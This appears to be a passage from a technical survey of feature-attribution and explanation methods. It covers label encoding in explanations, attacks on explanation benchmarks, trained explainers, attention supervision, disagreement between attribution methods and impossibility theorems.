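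Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, explain why this can happen. They say that an explanation encodes the label if the fact that the selector chose certain parts adds information about the label beyond the values of those parts. Let $x_v$ be the values of the parts in a set $v$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chose exactly that set. The explanation is free of encoding if, for practically every selection that occurs,

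$$P(y \mid x_v,\, E_v = 1) = P(y \mid x_v)$$

In the example with two digits, a black top-left pixel alone leaves the probability of a 0 at one half, but knowing that the selector chose that pixel raises the probability to 1.

One of their examples uses three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each worth 0 or 1. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. A selector that shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$ encodes the label, because its choice reveals the hidden coin $c$. The label is 1 with probability 0.7 given only that $a = 1$, but with probability 0.9 given also that the selector chose to show $a$. The table gives the scores that an ideal EVAL-X would assign to four selectors. The last column is the average logarithm of the probability that EVAL-X gives to the correct label, and higher is better.

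| Coins shown | Encodes the label? | Accuracy | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ if $c = 1$, otherwise $b$ | yes | 90% | −0.44 |
| Always $c$ | no | 50% | −0.69 |
| Always $a$ | no | 70% | −0.61 |
| $c$, and whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters | no | 90% | −0.33 |

In the last row, the selector that hides $c$ ties with the complete explanation on accuracy, which fits the small gap in the simulation. The complete explanation scores best on log-probability, and Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible score on this measure never encodes. But if the selector may show only one coin, the encoding selector scores best, and such limits are common because people want short explanations.

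They therefore measure encoding directly, as the average mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the visible values:

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\,I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v)\,\big]$$

This is zero exactly when there is no encoding. It is 0.69 for the two digits, which is all of the uncertainty about the label, and 0.10 for the coins. Their new score, STRIPE-X, ranks every explanation without encoding above every explanation with it. They used STRIPE-X to find encoding in explanations that a large language model had generated for the sentiment of film reviews.

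That ranking is stricter than most users would want. A selector that always reveals the same black corner never encodes anything, so STRIPE-X must rank it above one that shows nearly all the right evidence but encodes slightly. A selection without encoding is easier to interpret, but it isn't necessarily informative or faithful to a particular model.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, attacked EVAL-X by building explanations that used nothing from a film review classifier except its predicted label. From each review, they chose the words most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words per review, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on whole reviews. The attack went undetected because they counted only a drop of more than 10% as detection. With five words or fewer, EVAL-X's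 accuracy fell enough for the attack to be detected. But if they could query EVAL-X itself, one word was enough, because they could pick any word for which it gave the desired label.

EVAL-X's assessment of the ten words is correct in one sense, because they do predict the label. But the experiment shows that words can predict the label without being the ones the classifier used. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a review reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector can recognise the negative opinion from "not great" and then reveal "terrible", which is generally a stronger sign of a bad review but here describes the day.

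### Explainers trained on removal scores

Another option is to keep the original model in the training process and reward the explainer for the model's response to masked inputs. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, do this with an explainer called AHA, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{Deletion} - \text{Insertion}$$

plus a small penalty for isolated bright pixels. A slight change in a map usually leaves the order of the parts the same, so the exact scores provide no useful gradient. Schinagl and colleagues replace exact sorting with a smooth approximation. If two regions have nearly equal scores, each is partly hidden at the first step, and the explainer can learn from the effect of hiding one a little more and the other a little less.

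The table gives results for an image transformer on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills. MDA searches for a good order separately for each photograph, and TIS runs the transformer on many subsets of the photograph's patches.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
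| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

AHA trains on the same two scores that the table reports. In the last row, it also adjusts to each test picture using those scores, so some improvement was certain. Its speed is a real advantage, since one pass takes about a seventieth of the time TIS needs. But the scores alone can't rule out the problem that Zhang and McMillan demonstrated, in which optimised masks create a pattern that the network recognises. Schinagl and colleagues were aware of this risk, so they trained with whole regions instead of single pixels and varied the size and position of the grid. Running the explainer on a black picture, as Zhang and McMillan did, would test whether these precautions worked.

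Schinagl and colleagues also report results on scores that AHA was not trained on. When removed parts were filled in with ROAD's method, the gap between removing the least and the most important parts first was 0.555 for AHA and 0.543 for TIS. On a measure that accounts for the size of the scores, MDA did better than AHA, 0.497 to 0.471. Both are still removal tests, so they closely resemble the training objective. AHA's maps also matched the outlines of objects well. Schinagl and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps are not an artefact of training, but AHA builds on a large pretrained image network, which could help it trace objects regardless of what the classifier uses.

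In their most independent test, they retrained the classifier with a small white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses, and it then recognised all sunglasses with the circle. An AHA explainer trained for the original classifier at first highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses and missed the circle. As it refined its maps using the new classifier's responses, the highlight moved to the circle. These are selected examples without a success rate, but they suggest that refinement can find a shortcut the explainer never encountered in training.

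The initial failure occurs because AHA, without refinement, computes its map from the picture and the name of a class, and does not use the classifier's weights or activations. Replacing those weights with random ones would not change the map for a given class. The map is a prediction, based on other pictures, of which parts the classifier needs. A stronger test would train a new explainer for a classifier with a hidden shortcut, and count how often the explainer's unrefined maps show the shortcut.

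Gu and colleagues do not train an explainer, but their search for sufficient regions overlaps with the insertion score in the same way. Deletion is a more independent check because the search did not optimise it. On ResNet-101, starting a greedy search from a TRACE mask raised insertion from 0.841 to 0.848 on correctly classified pictures, but worsened deletion from 0.130 to 0.142. On another image network, insertion rose from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. For these classifiers, the new maps were better at finding sufficient evidence but worse at finding necessary evidence. However, both scores improved slightly when two vision-language models answered questions about whether an object was present.

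### Changing the map or changing the model

Attention supervision raises a different problem, because the model being explained also changes. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, train image classifiers with outlines of the object in each picture. What they call attention is a Grad-CAM map with values between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is its average value inside the outline and $\beta$ its average outside, training minimises

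$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda(\beta - \alpha)$$

The experiments covered six kinds of network and used images of breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. On pets, the overlap between map and outline (IoU) was 67% to 80% with CAMAL and 4% to 11% with ordinary training. CAMAL optimises almost this same quantity, so the higher overlap shows that the training succeeded, but not that the maps show the evidence the network uses.

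Imagine a classifier that gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "boat" and relies mostly on the water. Supervision could have either of two effects:

| Classifier | Map highlights | Probability with boat hidden | Probability with water replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before supervision | water | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Only the map has changed | boat | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The model has changed too | boat | 0.2 | 0.85 |

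The map overlaps the outline equally well in the last two rows. But in the middle row, supervision has made a faithful map unfaithful, and the classifier will still fail on a boat on a trailer. In the last row, supervision has corrected the classifier, and the map is faithful. The original classifier may also have used the boat all along, and Grad-CAM failed to show it. Supervision could then improve the map without changing the evidence the classifier uses.

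Hundal and colleagues also ran removal tests, which CAMAL does not optimise and on which the map in the middle row would score poorly. CAMAL's area under the removal curve was 39% lower, and its area under the insertion curve 35.3% higher, than for a method that takes its target regions from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Compared with ordinary training, the improvements were only 13.6% and 6.4%. Much of the larger gain is therefore due to the weakness of the CLIP-based method, whose maps seem to have done worse than those of ordinarily trained networks.

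Even the smaller gain is hard to interpret, because each map was tested on its own network, and networks can respond differently to damaged pictures. In an extreme example, Hsia and colleagues gave a film review classifier a component that detected when a test had removed words and then returned whatever confidence gave the best score. Comprehensiveness for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the explanations and the predictions for complete reviews stayed the same. CAMAL has no such component, but a better removal score after retraining doesn't necessarily mean a better map.

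Higher accuracy does not prove that a model uses the outlined region either. CAMAL classified more pictures correctly than ordinary training in 16 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, so it did change the models' behaviour. But it beat the CLIP-based method in only half of the combinations, even though that method's maps overlapped the outlines by no more than 12.5%. The gain in accuracy may come from the extra constraint on training instead. In four versions of the video game Doom, CAMAL moved the maps of game-playing networks onto the relevant targets but did not reliably improve their play.

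Researchers could use the outlines for a more direct test that does not depend on Grad-CAM or any other map. They could hide the outlined object, or replace everything around it, in the same pictures for both networks. If supervision has taught a network to use the object, hiding the object should lower its confidence more than before, and changing the background should lower it less.

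## Why do methods disagree about the same network, and what does that tell us?

Two attribution methods can produce different maps for the same prediction because they measure different things, so a conflict doesn't necessarily mean that one map is wrong. Jain and Wallace counted this kind of disagreement against attention when they found that it correlated only weakly with gradients. Developers often run several methods and trust what the maps have in common, but maps can also agree because they share a mistake.

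### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable, because LIME returns the slopes of a linear model while SHAP returns shares of the output. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

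From these answers, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the sets of $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in two maps, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}, \qquad \text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in T_a \cap T_b : \text{rank}_a(s) = \text{rank}_b(s)\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement counts shared features with the same sign, and signed rank agreement also requires the same rank. The other two measures compare how the maps order a set of features the user chooses. One is rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order.

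Suppose one map of a cat photograph ranks four regions by absolute score as ear, eye, whisker, sofa, and another ranks them as eye, ear, sofa, whisker. The second map gives the eye a negative score, and all the other scores in both maps are positive.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top three | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement, top three | 0 |
| Sign agreement, top three | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement, top three | 0 |
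| Rank correlation, all four | 0.6 |
| Pairs in the same order, all four | 2/3 |

These maps are fairly similar or have nothing in common, depending on the measure. The measures also have different chance levels. When comparing the top $k$ of $d$ features, two random rankings have an average feature agreement of $k/d$ and an average rank agreement of $1/d$. For the top five of seven features, these are 0.71 and 0.14, so a feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance.

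Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets. Two were tables, one of criminal defendants with 7 features and one of loan applicants with 20. The third contained news sentences, and the fourth contained photographs. The experiments used six types of model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-18, though the number of models given in the paper's abstract is eight.

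| Data and model | Result |
|---|---|
| Defendants, neural network | 10 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants |
| News, recurrent network | Rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1 |
| Photographs divided into regions, ResNet-18 | LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a rank agreement of 0.85 |
| Photographs as single pixels, ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

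The methods generally disagreed more about loan applicants than about defendants, and at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features and more complex models both increase disagreement. The strong agreement on regions of photographs is less surprising given that LIME and KernelSHAP both hide regions and fit a linear model to the results. The regions also came from annotators' outlines of objects, so each picture probably had few to rank.

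### How people choose between conflicting maps

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of maps for the defendant network. For each pair of methods, the team chose the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated most. Even so, participants said in 68% of their answers that the maps mostly or completely disagreed.

When maps conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP's 66.7% of the time and gradient times input's only 7.0% of the time. They cited a method's theory or how recently it had appeared in 33% of cases, preferred the map that better matched their intuition in 32%, and said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data in 23%. A map that matches intuition is plausible but not necessarily faithful, and a method's publication date is not evidence about the network. Only 14 participants reported meeting such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them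 followed personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way of deciding, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

### Agreement on text models

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, asked whether Jain and Wallace's standard was fair to attention. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two ways of estimating Shapley values, Grad-SHAP (which builds on integrated gradients) and Deep-SHAP (which builds on DeepLIFT). They tested a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and used attention rollout to get DistilBERT's attention score for each word. The table gives the average Kendall's $\tau$ for film reviews (IMDB) and for sentence pairs (MNLI), where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

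| Methods compared | IMDB, BiLSTM | IMDB, DistilBERT | MNLI, BiLSTM | MNLI, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
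| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Attention is the outlier on the BiLSTM, especially for film reviews, but nearly all the methods disagree with one another on DistilBERT. LIME and integrated gradients rank about 83% of word pairs from film reviews in the same order for the BiLSTM but only 55% for DistilBERT, and chance would give 50%. A weak correlation with LIME on DistilBERT therefore doesn't show that attention is worse than integrated gradients, because integrated gradients matches LIME no better.

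Neely and colleagues also point out that heat maps can look alike and still have a low correlation. In one sentence from a film review, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", yet the average $\tau$ was 0.01. Unimportant words cause much of this problem. If two maps rank the same two words at the top of a 40-word text and order the other 38 at random, the expected $\tau$ is only

$$\frac{2 \times 38 + 1}{40 \times 39 / 2} \approx 0.10$$

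Finally, they object that agreement tests assume a single correct ranking, although several may be faithful. They advise people to try several methods and check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task. Their case against agreement tests is convincing, but matching human intuition measures plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against judging faithfulness by plausibility.

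### Where the differences come from

The gradient measures sensitivity, while gradient times input measures contribution. In the earlier example of a single unit, they ranked different inputs first and both were correct. This explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found across models. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs conflicted strongly. They conflicted even on logistic regression, where anyone can read the weights, so this kind of conflict does not require a complicated model.

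The choice of baseline can change even the sign of a feature's score. Suppose a loan model adds 2 points for each unit of income, and an applicant's income is 3 units. Income contributes +6 points compared with a baseline of 0, but −4 compared with an average income of 5. It helps this applicant relative to someone with no income and hurts them relative to the average applicant. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with an average baseline disagreed on the sign of most features.

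Methods also differ in what they assume about missing features. Suppose a model computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. If a Shapley method replaces missing features independently of the remaining ones, $x_1$ gets all the credit. If it estimates them from the remaining features, $x_1$ can be inferred from $x_2$, so each gets half. Only the independent version shows the evidence the model used, since changing $x_2$ alone never affects the output. The other version shows which features carry information about the output.

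Methods also disagree because they cover different neighbourhoods of inputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat common methods as different ways of approximating a model by a simpler function near the input, as Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, a line fitted between 1.5 and 2.5 has a slope of 0, while a line fitted between 0 and 4 has a slope of about 0.16. Both lines describe the function around 2, but over different distances. Han and colleagues also proved that an approximation based on perturbed inputs will fail to match the model in some neighbourhood.

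Finally, methods can disagree because many of them only estimate the quantity they define. Estimation error cannot explain most of the disagreement about the defendants, because Krishna and colleagues computed exact Shapley values from all 128 combinations of the seven features and ran the other sampling methods until their scores settled. It matters more for text, where a 44-word sentence has about 18 trillion combinations of words and they sampled 500. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are supposed to estimate the same values, so their correlation of 0.11 on DistilBERT suggests that at least one of them estimates those values poorly for that model.

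### One method with five fills

Disagreement can be just as strong within one method. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They used only occlusion, but varied the size and shape of the patches they replaced and what they replaced them with. They scored each patch by how much replacing it lowered the average probability of water across the rest of the area the network had marked as water. A negative score means replacing the patch made the network more confident that this area was water.

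For images with wide rivers and a lot of water, the signs depended on the fill:

| Fill | Water patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
| Average background value | positive | negative |
| The patch's own pixels, shuffled | negative | positive |
| Lowest value in each radar channel | mostly positive, lower | mostly positive, higher |

Someone using the average background would conclude that the network relies on the water and that the background hinders it, while someone who shuffled the pixels would conclude the opposite. Two other fills, a random value typical of the surroundings and a patch from another image, gave results similar to those from the average background, probably because most random patches are background.

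Each fill changes the image in a different way. Water usually reflects little radar and looks dark, so the lowest value resembles water. Putting it on land adds false water to the image, which can make the land seem important. Shuffling keeps a patch's brightness but breaks up its structure, so it mostly reveals dependence on the borders between water and land. Patch size also matters, because a 128 × 128 pixel patch over a narrow river also covers the land on both sides, and its single score mixes the effects of all three.

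Schlegel and Hänsch then ran a deletion test, for which they had to choose new replacement values. When they used random noise, the network classified the altered patches as water regardless of their original content, and it no longer detected real water reliably. They therefore replaced water with the average background and background with the average water. Maps made with the lowest value did badly. The overlap between predicted and true water hardly changed until the test had removed most of the background and reached the water. Shuffling did well in images with small or narrow areas of water, but Schlegel and Hänsch warn that this may be a coincidence. The patches were larger than many of the rivers, so shuffling mixed water with land, and the map highlighted the water because its borders had disappeared.

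Another reason to doubt the test is that its formula seems to count the whole area of predicted water, including the parts already painted over. If so, any map that ranks water first will produce an early fall, even if the network does not need that water to recognise the rest.

### Checking the settings first

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a conflict between methods. The user first checks that both methods explain the same output, such as the score before the softmax, and divide the input into the same features. Next, the user compares the baselines and how each method handles missing features. The user then reruns each method with more samples or steps to measure its estimation error. The user should report that the methods really disagree only if the conflict remains after these checks.

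Few published comparisons give enough detail for this, so Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item reporting checklist. It covers the model and output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the treatment of missing features, the path or sampling scheme, the method's mathematical guarantees, and the number of samples. It also includes a randomisation test, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

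By this standard, a gradient map and a KernelSHAP map don't really disagree, because they measure different quantities. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement under different choices reflects the choices and not the model. This is too strong if the user knows the choices. In the earlier two-input examples, occlusion scores each input below its Shapley value for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and above it for $x_1 x_2$. The direction of the difference distinguishes inputs that can replace each other from inputs that have an effect only together. In the flood images, the conflict between fills suggests that the network uses both brightness and borders, which neither map alone would have shown.

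### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods with two properties. One is completeness, which here allows the baseline to be a distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

The other property is a restricted form of linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ must get the score it would get from $f_j$ alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

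The theorem concerns what happens when feature $j$ moves by at most a small distance $\delta$ and the other features stay still. Pick any two ways the output might respond, such as rising and falling. A user who sees only the attribution scores must decide which response is the true one. Let specificity be the probability of recognising the first response correctly, in the worst case over all models that behave that way, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. Then, for every complete and linear method and every rule for reading its scores,

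$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves exactly 1. The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the small interval around $x_j$. It also requires the set of possible models to include functions that behave in either way inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this second condition, but a set containing only linear models does not.

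For example, if a model has a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, completeness requires the feature's score to equal $f(2) - f(0)$.

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(2)$ | Score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $\min(1, x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $2x$ up to $x = 1$, then $3 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $\max(x/2,\, 1 - x/2)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first three models have the same score, although a small increase in $x$ raises one model's output, leaves another's unchanged and lowers the third's. The last model has a score of zero but behaves exactly like the first one near the input. A feature can therefore have a positive score even if increasing it wouldn't increase the output, or a score of zero even if small changes to it affect the output.

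The theorem rules out using these scores, without knowing more about the model, to tell a loan applicant which way to change a feature or to check whether a model responds to small changes in a watermark. The scores are still informative, and those in the table correctly show how much the output would change if the feature went back to its baseline. The gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes perfectly, though it can fail for larger ones.

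The theorem's proof constructs models for which every complete and linear method gives feature $j$ the same score, and that score does not reflect how the model behaves near the input. This differs from Sarpong and Commey's description of the theorem as showing that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs. For a family of simple polynomials with one random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the score has a different sign from the slope in a quarter to a half of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image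 tests used single pixels, so they are weak evidence on whether a map can find a whole object.

A direct alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. If the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in the feature, $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

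For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require about 20,000 runs for a probability of over 90%.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring each feature separately fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features, which fits cases such as $x_1 x_2$, where neither input has any effect without the other.

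### Agreement without faithfulness

For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), the gradient, gradient times input and occlusion all wrongly give both inputs a score of zero. They agree because they all miss redundant evidence, so adding more methods of the same kind would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

Two methods can agree because their formulas are related. Excitation backprop and one version of LRP follow the same rule, so a match between them is not independent confirmation. Two methods that both trace the outlines of objects may also match, whatever the network has learned. Agreement supports a map only if the methods would probably have disagreed had the map been wrong.

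### Averaging, retraining or choosing

One response to conflicting maps is to average them. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention earlier work that combined explanations to make them more stable. Averaging helps if the maps are noisy estimates of the same quantity, because independent errors partly cancel. It can also make sense to average over several baselines that the user has chosen and reported. But the average of a sensitivity and a contribution has no clear meaning, and averaging can't remove a mistake that all the maps share. Averaging also gives more weight to an approach that several of the methods share. In an average of integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP and LIME, the approach shared by the first two would get roughly twice the weight of LIME.

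Another response is to train the model so that its explanations agree. Schwarzschild and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty shrinks as the gradient and integrated gradients become more strongly correlated, in both their scores and their ranks. They trained small networks on three tabular datasets. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, it rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity, and on all three datasets the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

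The penalty changes the network, so it doesn't show which map was right about the original. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that stronger penalties made the networks closer to linear. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so it equals the average gradient along the path that integrated gradients follows. A more linear network may be easier to explain. But linearity doesn't fully account for the improved agreement, because penalising large weights also made the networks more linear and hardly improved agreement.

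To check that the maps were still informative, they added random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME placed at least one of these in its top five for 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% with the penalty. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the figure fell from 43.1% to below 1%. This is evidence against the worst failure, in which the maps agree on meaningless features, but it does not test whether the maps rank the useful features correctly. The fall may also mean that the ordinary network had learned to use some of the random features, in which case its maps were right to include them.

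The best-supported approach is to choose the method that fits the question. The gradient is the natural choice for measuring the effect of a very small change. Occlusion with a stated fill tests more directly whether the answer needs part of a picture, and showing that part alone tests whether it is sufficient. Integrated gradients and Shapley values suit comparisons with a baseline that means something to the user, such as the average loan applicant. In each case, the user can check important results by making the change and running the model again.

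The question has to be specific enough to determine the settings as well as the method. For the flood images, "Does the network use the water?" leaves open what should replace the water. "Would it still mark the rest of the river if this stretch were dry land?" calls for replacing the water with realistic land. For a question about borders, shuffling the pixels is more informative, even though the signs on the map may be reversed.
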